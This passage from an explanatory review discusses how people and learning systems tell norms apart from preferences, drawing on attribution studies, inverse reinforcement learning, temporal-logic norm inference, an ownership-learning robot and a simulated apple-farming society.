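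The same effect appeared with a norm that has no moral content. In a related story, the chairman's programme would turn the company's products black, and the industry convention was to make them darker than blue or lighter than blue, depending on the version. Across several such stories combined, participants rated the result as more intentional when it broke the norm, whether the norm was moral or conventional. Uttich and Lombrozo also described a supervillain's henchmen, whose job is to do as much evil as possible. For a superhero's assistants, participants rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. For the henchmen this pattern disappeared, and helpful side effects were rated slightly more intentional. That experiment had only eight people in each condition, but it suggests that observers apply the norms of the group a person belongs to, even norms the observers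 find repugnant.

In a conference paper, *Moral norms inform mental state ascriptions*, Uttich and Lombrozo varied how bad the breach was. When the chairman went ahead despite a 95 per cent chance of harm, the average rating of intention was 5.50, compared with 4.31 when the chance was 5 per cent. Changing the chance of a benefit by the same amount made almost no difference. People who read about a harmful decision also expected the chairman to behave worse in future than people who knew nothing about him did. Reading about a helpful decision shifted predictions less. The difference was weaker for a similar story about a doctor.

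Uttich and Lombrozo describe a breach as evidence of relative value: the chairman values profit more than the part of the environment he is willing to damage. But the breach does not reveal exactly what he likes, because he may be unusually keen on profit or unusually unconcerned about the standard, and either would lead him to break it. Likewise, someone who sits on the forbidden bench may love the bench or may not mind the neighbours.

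### Essays written to order

If conforming reveals so little, observers should mostly ignore it. A famous series of experiments found that they don't. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked students at Duke University to read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and estimate what its writer really thought. Some students read that the writer had chosen which side to take. Others read that an instructor had assigned it. In a second experiment, the essay became the opening statement for a college debate, where people often have to argue for things they don't believe. The estimates ran from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly in favour:

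| | After a pro-Castro essay | After an anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, writer chose | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First experiment, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Second experiment, writer chose | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second experiment, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Learning that the writer had no choice only halved the gap. If readers had ignored the assigned essays completely, the gap in those rows would have been zero. The readers had noticed the instruction. When Jones and Harris asked them how free the writer of an assigned pro-Castro essay had been, the average answer was about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. In the second experiment, some readers had to write an essay to order before judging someone else's, but this had no consistent effect on their estimates. A third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation,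 also found that people inferred attitudes from assigned positions.

This tendency, which psychologists call correspondence bias, is the error in the bench example applied to opinions. For decades most researchers considered it a failure of reasoning, but Jones and Harris were more cautious. They thought readers might have seen some room for choice even in an assignment, or might have doubted that someone could produce such arguments without partly believing them.

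Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, defend the readers. Building on a 1995 argument by Morris and Larrick, they point out that an assigned essay is useless as evidence of the writer's views only if everyone would have written it. Suppose half of all students support Castro and half oppose him, and that supporters always write a pro-Castro essay when told to. If 70 per cent of opponents also do so, a reader should raise the probability that the writer is a supporter from 0.50 to 0.59, but if 98 per cent do, the probability barely changes. Assuming that everyone obeys would be unreasonable, since fewer than 70 per cent of students in a 1980 study complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial school policy.

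Walker and colleagues' own model treats attitudes and situations as matters of degree and adds them to get the log odds of an act, as the bench example did with liking and the norm. With an assignment strong enough to make 88 per cent of neutral writers comply, the model reproduces the pattern Jones and Harris found. But it assumes that attitudes vary widely, and on those figures roughly one writer in four would defy the assignment. That may be about right for a controversial school policy, but it seems high for a debating team. Walker and colleagues did not try to fit the exact numbers, and they accept that readers might have made two mistakes instead of none, overestimating the power of the assignment and then failing to discount the essay enough. They prefer their own account because it is simpler. It also explains a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that people neglect situations.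 When readers in a 1982 study were told what the writer already believed, they still inferred that the experimenters had been pressing for that side.

An inference can be reasonable given a person's assumptions and still be wrong. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, notes that when researchers collected essays that real people wrote under instruction, readers' estimates of the writers' views were closer to the essays than to what the writers said they believed. According to Jennings, two conditions must hold for an assigned essay to give no evidence of its writer's views. Whoever assigns the sides must ignore the writers' views, and the pressure to comply must be equally effective whatever those views are.

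Most jobs don't meet the first condition, because people choose their occupations and employers choose their staff. A nurse who spends all day with patients is doing what the job requires, but people who dislike patients are less likely to become nurses. A learner that discounted everything people do at work would lose this information about their preferences. This reasoning doesn't apply to norms that people are born into, because they didn't choose them.

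How people comply can also indicate what they prefer. Jones and Harris had some readers judge essays that argued both sides. Readers rated the writer as more favourable to Castro when the writer had been told to attack him (about 40) than when told to defend him (33). Later work found that a weak essay on an assigned side led readers to infer the opposite view, much as a lukewarm letter of recommendation can count against a candidate. The freelance worker's choices offered no comparable evidence. A learner that records only whether someone did a task will miss signs of reluctance in how they did it.

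### Roles and relationships as facts about the situation

The essay studies and the freelance model both explain behaviour by a person's mental states, then allow for outside pressure. In *The Institutional Stance* (2025), Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, who also worked on the freelance study, call this kind of mental explanation the mentalistic stance. They propose that people also have an institutional stance, which explains behaviour by interlocking roles and the rule-like expectations attached to them. Someone using the institutional stance can predict that a bus driver will stop at the next stop without wondering what the driver wants. They argue that this ability appears early in childhood, and that only humans can use it to build and revise models of whole institutions.

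Research on children that Uttich and Lombrozo review fits this account. Young children predict that someone will follow a norm even if that person doesn't know about it or would prefer to do something else. Older children and adults quite often expect people to act on their preferences instead. The freelance study is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the proposal. Its participants knew exactly which tasks belonged to the role, but they still judged how much a worker liked a task mainly by how many times the worker chose it.

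Chen and colleagues put relationships into inverse planning in a similar spirit. They treat the relationship between two people as a feature of their surroundings, like a wall or a long walk, and calculate the discomfort in the burrito stories from how intimate the pair are:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy increases. If γ is 1 and biting from the same burrito has a risk of 3, the discomfort is 2.7 for a pair with an intimacy of 0.1 and 0.3 for a pair with an intimacy of 0.9.

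The results match Uttich and Lombrozo's argument about breaches. Participants took sharing food as stronger evidence of wanting it when the pair had a formal relationship than when they were a couple, because the formal pair had more awkwardness to overcome. Chen and colleagues also told participants how much a pair wanted the food and asked them about the relationship. Biting from the same burrito suggested that the two were close, but less strongly if they were very hungry or a knife was hard to find. The model predicted these judgments as accurately as it had predicted those about desire. It also worked for sharing lip balm, sleeping under one blanket and comparing salaries, even with the weights the researchers had estimated from the food stories.

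These participants reasoned much more like a Bayesian model than those who watched the freelance worker. One possible reason is that each story contained a single action, so there was nothing to count. Another, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that people can manage this kind of reasoning when they compare the action with only a few alternatives. In their model, a language model lists other things the pair in each story could have done and rates each for effort and risk. The choice of alternatives matters a great deal. For example, sharing a burrito is weak evidence of intimacy if it is the last one at a truck that is about to close.

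## Two robots: consent in care and ownership of objects

The people who judged the freelance worker and burrito stories already knew what the job or relationship called for. A robot starting work in a home or hospital has to learn such rules, and ordinary IRL can only combine them with everything else in a reward function. Some roboticists therefore want robots to learn rules as explicit statements, separate from any reward. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) use the term "norm inference" for learning these explicit rules from behaviour.

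They compared it with IRL using a simulated robot that looks after an ailing person and should give care only while the person consents. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1, and the latest signal applies until another replaces it. The robot then either gives care or does not. It can observe whether it gave care at the previous step and whether the person has just sent a signal.

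### Writing and finding a rule about time

Kasenberg and colleagues wrote the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Besides the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", it has four operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
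| p U q | q will become true, and p is true until then |

The consent rule is:

G[(consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((not X careGiven) U consentGiven))]

Since careGiven describes the previous step, "X careGiven" means the robot gives care now. The formula therefore requires that once the person consents, the robot gives care until the person withdraws consent, and that it then holds back until the person consents again.

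Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already designed a way to search for such formulas. It relies on a violation cost, which measures how far a sequence of events departs from a rule. The cost is the lowest total weight of steps that a program must delete for the remaining steps to satisfy the rule. Step t has a weight of γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so later breaches count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rule is that a room must always be clean. A room that is dirty only at steps 2 and 3 has a violation cost of 0.81 + 0.73, or 1.54, while a room that is always dirty has a cost of 10. A record of only whether the rule was broken would be the same for both rooms.

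The program then scores each candidate rule:

score = violation cost of the observed behaviour − violation cost of random behaviour

A good rule has a very negative score, because the demonstrator satisfies it far better than someone acting at random would. A rule that nobody could break scores zero. The program also counts the symbols in each formula and keeps the formulas that no other candidate beats on both fit and length. To find them, it starts with 100 formulas and recombines and alters them over 50 generations.

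Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner whose rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In all 20 runs, the search missed that rule and returned two shorter formulas: that the room is always clean, and that at every step the room is clean or will be later. The second also fit slightly better than the true rule. They reasonably argue that these formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same actions. But the true rule told the robot what to do, whereas the formulas describe a result that might simply be the robot's goal. A search that favours short formulas will infer a goal instead of a duty whenever the goal takes fewer symbols to write.

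The method does better at distinguishing what someone tries to do from what happens. In another test, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of success. When the program scored formulas by the states that the demonstrator reached, 18 of 20 runs returned a formula that nothing could satisfy. When it scored them by the demonstrator's actions, all 20 runs found the right rule. But the search is slow, and the action-based version took about nine hours in the vacuum cleaner example, whose world had only 77 states.

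### Why the reward learner failed at consent

Kasenberg and colleagues tested IRL on the consent task in 500 trials. In each, a program that followed the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. An IRL algorithm inferred a reward function from them, and the researchers watched a robot use that function for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot chose the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps. A robot that tossed a coin would be wrong about half the time, so IRL had learned almost nothing useful.

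The researchers did not run norm inference on this task. They argue that it could find the rule in principle, but that finding such a long formula would take a long time. The experiment is therefore evidence against one version of IRL, but it does not show that norm inference would have succeeded.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, because the reward functions in standard IRL depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, while the latest consent signal may have come many steps earlier. This explanation does not quite fit their example. The robot can observe whether it gave care at the previous step, and if it has obeyed the rule since the last signal, it can work out from this what the signal was. It can comply by repeating its last action until a new signal arrives.

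A likelier cause is the form of the reward function. The researchers used the six possible states as the features for IRL's rewards. In this simulation, the next state depends only on the robot's current action and on random signals, so a reward based on states alone makes giving care equally attractive whether or not the person has consented. A robot maximising that reward would always give care, never give care or be indifferent, and would be wrong about half the time in each case. A reward that also depended on the action could have produced the right behaviour, for example by awarding a point for following a new signal and for repeating the last action when there was no new signal.

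*Value Alignment or Misalignment*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), has a cleaner example of missing memory. A robot moves between two end states through a middle one. From the middle, its norms require it to continue to the end it did not just come from. The middle state looks the same each time, so a robot without memory will choose wrongly half the time, whatever reward function it has.

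An engineer could fix either example by adding the missing fact to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but argue that an engineer who knew which past facts mattered would practically know the norm already. Recording the robot's whole history would not help either, because no state would ever occur twice and the robot could not generalise. The remaining option is for a program to learn what to remember. Norm inference does this by converting each candidate formula into a small machine that tracks the relevant history, though Kasenberg and colleagues say other methods might also work.

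Other methods now infer reward machines. A reward machine is a set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and rewards that depend on the current state. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a way to infer one from optimal behaviour without observing its rewards or memory states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also infer the labels that make the memory state change. Kasenberg and colleagues had conceded another objection to norm inference, which is that somebody has to supply propositions such as consentGiven before the search can begin. Inferring the labels bears on that objection.

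Shehab and colleagues start from the probability of each action after each possible history. If two histories end in the same ordinary state but lead to different action probabilities, the demonstrator must be in a different memory state after each. Their program collects such pairs and looks for labels and memory states that separate the two histories in every pair. They prove that histories of up to n × m² steps are enough, where n is the number of ordinary states and m is the most memory states the machine could have. With six ordinary states and three memory states (no signal yet, consent given and consent withdrawn), that would be 54 steps. The memory states have no names, so a person would still have to recognise that one of them represents consent.

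Better memory would not reveal the demonstrator's motives. The demonstrator in the consent test was a program that minimised violations and had no likes or dislikes. A nurse who loves helping willing patients and hates intruding on unwilling ones might act exactly as the program did, with no rule in mind. Shehab and colleagues treat two reward machines as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour, so their method would not distinguish the nurse from the program.

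Kasenberg and colleagues also applied norm inference to demonstrators that had no norms. In each of 50 trials, they assigned random rewards to the 16 cells of a grid, let a program learn the best way to move around, and searched its behaviour for rules. A second program that followed the resulting rules often collected nearly as much reward as the first. The researchers consider this a strength and compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. But the result is a problem for telling norms from preferences, because the search can turn a preference for certain cells into a rule about visiting them. Finding a rule that fits is therefore not evidence that anyone was following one.

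### Reasons and roads not taken

Arnold and colleagues also had a broader criticism of IRL than its lack of memory. They argue that people judge an action by the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norms that apply and what the person would have done in other circumstances. Someone in a queue might explain their behavior with a personal reason ("I am standing in line for a ticket") or a norm ("this is how a line works"). A robot that had only learned to stand there could give neither explanation. The same norm can also lead to very different actions. To help somebody in pain, one person might call a nurse and another might rush over to hold their hand.

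Arnold and colleagues' example of a shop shows why the alternatives matter. An agent can buy a trinket for 30 dollars, steal it or leave without it. The trinket is worth 60 dollars to the agent, and getting caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Stealing is the best option whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent, and an IRL learner that watched such an agent would learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues use the example to warn against learning from bad behaviour, but it also applies to good behaviour. If the chance of getting caught is 50 per cent, a customer who would never steal and one who fears only the penalty will both pay, although only the first would still pay if the shop removed its cameras.

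These are strong objections to a single reward function that mixes everything together, but engineers can give norms their own terms. In 2020, Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, proposed a version of IRL with one reward function for the task and another for each norm:

reward = φ₀R₀ + φ₁R₁ + ... + φₖRₖ

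R₀ is the reward for the task, and the other R terms are the rewards for norms. The weights φ add up to one and depend on the robot's state and context. The context consists of facts the robot does not control, such as whether a guest wants a drink. The method learns both the rewards and the weights from demonstrations.

At a simulated cocktail party, the robot had to reach the kitchen while stopping to serve guests who wanted something and keeping away from those who didn't. After training on 500 demonstrations, it behaved much like the expert. Its computing time grew in proportion to the number of guests, while that of three other IRL methods grew exponentially. However, the designers decided that one term was a task and the others were norms. An expert who simply enjoyed feeding hungry guests would have produced the same demonstrations. A change of context can distinguish this enjoyment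 from compliance with a norm only if the learner knows that the change affects the norm but not the enjoyment.

### "That's mine"

The second robot learns mostly from what people tell it. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns who owns which objects and what ownership forbids. Its rules are short statements, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which prohibits throwing away anything that belongs to somebody. The robot may do anything the rules don't forbid. It also keeps a list of permissions and prohibitions for particular objects, which allows for exceptions. For each object, it estimates the probability that each person owns it. If it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. A person sets how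 strong a rule must be before the robot obeys it.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker tells the robot that Casey owns the mug, that it must not pick it up, and that ownership is the reason. Other remarks may contain only one of these facts. The system builds a general rule from prohibitions on particular objects. It starts with a rule that covers everything and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers too many permitted objects. When somebody states a rule outright, the system may narrow it to fit what it already knows. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

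The robot can also infer from a prohibition that an object has an owner. Suppose it estimates a 50 per cent chance that a block belongs to somebody, and the only relevant rule forbids throwing away owned things. If somebody forbids it to throw the block away, its estimate rises to 100 per cent. But if the block is red and another rule already forbids throwing away red things, the estimate stays at 50 per cent, because that rule is enough to explain the prohibition. This effect is called explaining away. A prohibition that the current rules did not predict might mean that the robot is wrong about the owner, or that there is a rule it hasn't learned. It looks for new rules only when more than 10 per cent of the instructions it has received conflict with its existing rules.

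The robot learns the rules from instruction and correction rather than by watching people. It notes where an object is, what colour it is and who last handled it, but uses these clues only to guess the owner. Tan and colleagues leave to future work how a robot could learn norms from the way people treat objects and each other.

In simulation, they gave the system 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people, and told it whether it could perform certain actions on some or all of the blocks. They then measured how often the learned rules classified an action correctly as allowed or forbidden:

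| Share of permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3 per cent of the time. When information was scarce or uncertain, the learned rules predicted most permissions correctly but often differed considerably in meaning from the true rules. In a more realistic test, the robot had to throw away every block that the rules allowed, and was corrected after each mistake. It made about 6 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

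The researchers also ran the system on Baxter, a real two-armed robot. After one person stopped it by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", it refused another person's request to throw the object away. When the second person claimed to be the sole owner, the robot complied. The system cannot check whether such a claim is honest.

The system also records prohibitions in the same form whether they come from a social norm or from one person's wishes, so it could mistake a personal preference for a norm. For example, one rule in the simulation forbade the robot from picking up anything that belonged to agent 2, although it could pick up everyone else's blocks. That rule may have reflected only agent 2's own preference, in which case it would not meet Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm.

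### What being told adds

A learner can still learn things from being told a rule that it cannot learn by watching. In the bench example, a neighbour could have told the learner about the disapproval in one remark. Instruction matters most for prohibitions that everyone obeys, because the learner never sees anyone break them. Arnold and colleagues add that a robot should not have to find out by trial and error that stabbing people is wrong.

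Prohibitions are harder to collect than prescriptions, both by watching people and by asking them for their rules. When Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of settings such as a library or a restaurant, those asked what one is "not allowed to do here" listed about 1.5 fewer actions per setting than those asked what one is "supposed to do here". In a further study, 100 people were slower to recognise prohibitions than prescriptions and less reliable at matching them to the right setting.

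A teacher can also wait for the robot to act and then comment. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared instruction with this kind of evaluation, using simulated teachers. The robot had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding cells of prohibited colours. At each step, the teacher either named the correct action or scored the one the robot had taken. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal, and a mixture of 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation offered the best compromise. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot mixed the two without prompting, and adjusted the mixture to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

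Both projects turned the teaching into a reward function. In the grid experiment, the teacher supplied a norm, but the robot learned only one number for each of five colours. A low number could mean either that a colour was forbidden or that the teacher disliked it.

A teacher's words can help a robot distinguish preferences from norms if the robot can record the two separately. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, which say what to do, from descriptions, which give information about the reward. The instruction "Don't sit there" could reflect either a dislike of the bench or a rule against sitting on it. The description "I like that bench, but the neighbours would complain" gives the personal preference and the norm separately.

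Few people volunteer that much. A receptionist who tells a robot that visitors may not bring in dogs has given good evidence that the building has a rule, but may adore dogs and think the rule is silly. Stating the rule may be part of the job, so it reveals little about the receptionist's own opinion, just as the assigned essays revealed little about their writers' opinions. A rule's wording also doesn't always reveal its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's spirit, and that existing proposals for machines that follow norms have not dealt with this. Knowing a rule's purpose would help a robot apply it sensibly, but would not show who agrees with it.

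### The duties of a supermarket shopper

More recent work has returned to learning explicit rules by watching. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little wrote that they knew of no method that could learn both simple and complex norms purely from the actions of people or programs that follow them. Their own learner starts very cautiously, treating any action it has not seen in a given state as forbidden. If it has seen only one action in that state, it treats that action as obligatory, and if it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted.

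They tested it in a simulated supermarket where shoppers can collide, steal carts or leave without paying. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, the learner succeeded almost every time from the start of its own training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The learner trained on demonstrations also committed no violations, because it only did what well-behaved shoppers had done and every action in the simulation had a predictable result. An IRL algorithm recovered a reward function similar to the one behind the demonstrations, but took about 50 hours.

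The learner found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 locations it had to consider. Most of these actions were probably just steps toward the baskets. The demonstrator was a program that lost a point for every step, so the penalty favored going straight there whether or not any norm applied. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner labels obligatory may just be the best one available, and that one it labels forbidden may only be inefficient.

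Their second algorithm looks for broader duties by comparing what changes between places that different shoppers all visit. From two shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a real norm, but putting food in the basket is just what people go to a supermarket to do. The algorithm treats both as duties, although a shopper gains something by taking the food and loses money by paying for it.

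## Simulated apple farmers: inferring rules from acts against self-interest

A learner that knew what shoppers wanted could have told the two supermarket duties apart, because only paying goes against the shopper's own interest. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, applies this idea to a small simulated society. Tan also worked on the tray study and the ownership robot. As in the tray models, the agents assume that everyone may be following the same norms while pursuing their own desires. When an agent sees another pass up an obvious gain, it takes this as evidence of a norm.

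### A farm with a dirty river

The agents live on a grid and earn reward by eating apples. Apples regrow faster near other apples, so a patch that has lost most of its fruit recovers slowly. They also regrow more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier, which it does unless an agent cleans it. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory, but an agent can still walk into another's territory and eat the apples there. Each agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an egalitarian, so a rule can apply to only one role.

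Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write a prohibition in two parts, an action and the result that makes it wrong. The rule against taking other people's apples is:

⟨move to a cell; the cell has an apple and is in someone else's territory⟩

An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. The cleaner's duty is:

⟨the river is over 30 per cent dirty and you are a cleaner; you have cleaned the river; 20 steps⟩

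A cleaner breaks this rule by not cleaning within 20 steps of the trigger. These templates cannot express the care robot's consent rule, which needs "until", but they are simple enough that the researchers could list every candidate rule in advance. There are 68 candidates, of which 31 are prohibitions and 37 are obligations.

The researchers call the whole set-up a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is a standard model of several agents acting in a shared world, each with its own reward. The augmentation gives each agent beliefs about which norms hold, and a cost for breaking them:

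total reward = personal reward − Σ P(norm) × norm cost

The sum runs over the norms that the agent's behaviour breaks. The equation is the same as the bench equation, except that the agent weights each norm cost by how sure it is that the norm exists. Eating an apple adds 1, each action subtracts 0.01 and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1, so the agent gains nothing by eating an apple that it is certain is forbidden. Nobody punishes violations, because the designers built the norm cost into the agent as a motive.

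Working out this sum for every possible combination of rules would take too long, so the agents use shortcuts. In some experiments an agent obeys every rule it is at least 95 per cent sure of and ignores the rest. In others it draws a set of rules at random, weighted by its beliefs, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. Either way, it gathers apples without breaking the prohibitions it is following until something triggers an obligation, which it then stops to fulfil.

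### An apple left on the tree

Suppose the learner sees a farmer walk past a ripe apple on the cleaner's land. It asks how likely this was if there is a rule against taking such apples, and how likely if there isn't. To answer, it works out what the farmer would gain from each available action under either assumption, then applies the softmax rule with σ at 1:

P(action | norm) ∝ exp(value of the action if the norm holds)

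Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the norm.

The real program plans many steps ahead. A simplified version with only two options, taking the apple or walking past, shows how the update works. Ignore the small cost of moving and whatever happens later, so that walking past is worth 0. Without the rule the apple is worth 1, and the farmer walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With the rule it is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and the farmer walks past half the time. Walking past is therefore about 1.86 times as likely if the rule exists. The learner gives every candidate rule a prior probability of 0.05, so its belief grows like this:

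| Apples passed | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.96 |

One apple left on the tree could easily be a lapse of attention. Ten are enough for the learner to start obeying the rule, whether one farmer left them or several did, because it assumes that the rule binds everybody. If somebody then takes an apple, the probability the learner assigns to the rule drops to just under 0.95, and it stops obeying until it has seen more apples left.

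A full Bayesian learner would do this for every possible combination of rules, but 68 candidate rules make about 300 billion billion combinations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead update the probability of each rule separately, as if it were the only one in force.

### More rules than anyone was following

In the main test, a single learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. There was one agent in each role, and all three were certain of the same five rules. The researchers ran this 13 times. They measured recall, the share of the real rules that the learner came to accept, and precision, the share of its accepted rules that were real:

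| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Watching for longer helped the learner find real rules but also led it to accept more false ones. By the end it had found about four of the five rules, but the averages imply that it had also accepted roughly nine that the others did not hold, up from one or two after 75 steps. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, recall was 0.57 and precision 0.06, which again implies about nine false rules. The number of false rules therefore seems to depend much more on the farm and how the learner reasons about it than on the number of real rules.

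The learner inferred some false rules about situations that never arose. It often concluded, for example, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. Agents kept cleaning the river, so it never got that dirty and nobody moved in those conditions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". This is the bench mistake in reverse, since the learner sees a norm where there is only a side effect of other behaviour. Believing the rule could do harm, because an agent that took it seriously would have a reason to stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

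Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The candidate list includes the rule against stepping onto someone else's apple and narrower versions that apply only when fewer than two, three or four other apples are nearby. Anyone who obeys the general rule also obeys the narrow ones. A learner that considered the rules together could explain the untouched apples by the general rule and leave the narrow ones near their starting probability, which is another case of explaining away. But this learner updates each rule separately, so the same untouched apple can count in full towards several rules. These duplicates lower the precision score without doing much damage, because an agent that already obeys the general rule loses nothing by believing the narrow ones. A precision of 0.32 therefore somewhat overstates how badly the learner would behave.

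The learner also missed a real rule, the farmers' duty to pay cleaners in apples. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this rule was only 0.4. To pay, a farmer had to catch a moving cleaner and often failed to do so in time. The learner tended to treat these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist. Scoring what the farmer tries to do, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did with their unlucky demonstrator, might work here, since chasing a cleaner while carrying apples is fairly good evidence that a farmer owes payment.

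### Rules passed down and rules made up

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules outlive the agents who first held them. They put six agents on the farm, two in each role, and three of the six started with the rules. When an agent died, a new one with the same role and almost no belief in any norm replaced it. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably prevent this.

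One reason is that a prohibition applies to everyone, so a newcomer can learn it from five other agents, while a new cleaner can learn the duty to clean only from the one other cleaner. The way the agents handled uncertainty about the rules probably made this worse. They drew a new set of rules to follow every 10 steps, so a cleaner might set off for the river, draw a set without the cleaning rule and go back to eating apples. Agents that saw this had less reason to believe in the duty, so they became less likely to perform it.

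In the last experiment, three agents started with no norms. Each occasionally tried a rule that it only half believed in. The others saw behaviour that fitted the rule, became more confident in it and followed it more often, until all three agreed. Many of the resulting rules were useless, such as never moving while facing east, which emerged in nearly half of the runs. (The appendix gives the figure as 0.46 per cent, but with only 13 runs it must mean 46 per cent.) Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the cause is the built-in penalty for breaking norms, which makes an agent obey a rule it believes in whether or not the rule does any good. They expect that agents that weighed which norms were worth following would settle on more useful rules.

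An observer who arrived late could correctly predict that none of these agents will move while facing east, but would be wrong to conclude that any of them dislikes the east or ever wanted the rule.

### What the learner knows before it starts

All of these inferences depend on the learner being given the farmers' reward for apples, so it never has to infer whether a farmer likes them. The mathematical framework allows each agent to have its own reward function, but in the experiments every agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple, and the learner uses the same value to predict what the others would do.

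It is like a learner in the bench example that has been told the person's liking is +1 and can work out from the total of −2 that the norm subtracts 3. It attributes to the norms whatever the personal reward can't explain.

If the learner did not know what the others liked, the same observations would be much weaker evidence for the rule. Suppose it gives the rule a prior probability of 0.05, as before, and another 0.05 to the possibility that this farmer doesn't care for apples from the cleaner's land. Either would reduce the value of those apples to nothing, so both predict the same behaviour. After the farmer has passed ten apples, the probability of the rule is 0.49 instead of 0.96, and it can never rise above 0.50 however many more the farmer passes.

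Watching more agents would help the learner tell duty from preference if the agents' tastes were independent, but not when a duty belongs to a single role. The three experienced agents in the main test each had a different role, so the learner saw only one cleaner. A cleaner who enjoyed the work would have looked much the same as one who did it out of duty.

In the researchers' tests, groups that followed the five rules gathered more apples in total than groups without them, and the cleaning duties seemed to account for much of the benefit. An agent that looked far enough ahead might therefore clean the river to get more apples for itself later. If the learner assumed that this agent was more short-sighted than it really was, it would mistake the agent's self-interest for obedience to a rule.

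The model's definition of a norm hides this problem. An agent that believes in a norm expects everyone to comply with it at least a certain share of the time. In Bicchieri's terms, this is an empirical expectation, not a normative one. If every agent found its neighbours' apples sour and left them alone, the rule against taking them would count as a norm under this definition, although nobody would object to a breach. The agents' predictions of each other's behaviour would fail only if a neighbour started growing sweeter apples.

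It is sometimes reasonable to assume that we know what people want. A farmer that eats apples at home all day has shown that it likes apples, and the ones across the boundary look the same. A learner could use this comparison to estimate the farmer's taste without being told it, as long as the farmer has no private reason to avoid the neighbour's land. Money is similar, since almost everyone would rather keep it than lose it. Such a comparison is much harder to find for cleaning a river, because the cleaner may never face the same job without a duty to do it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the agents' own rewards as unknown and identify those rewards by placing the agents in different groups.

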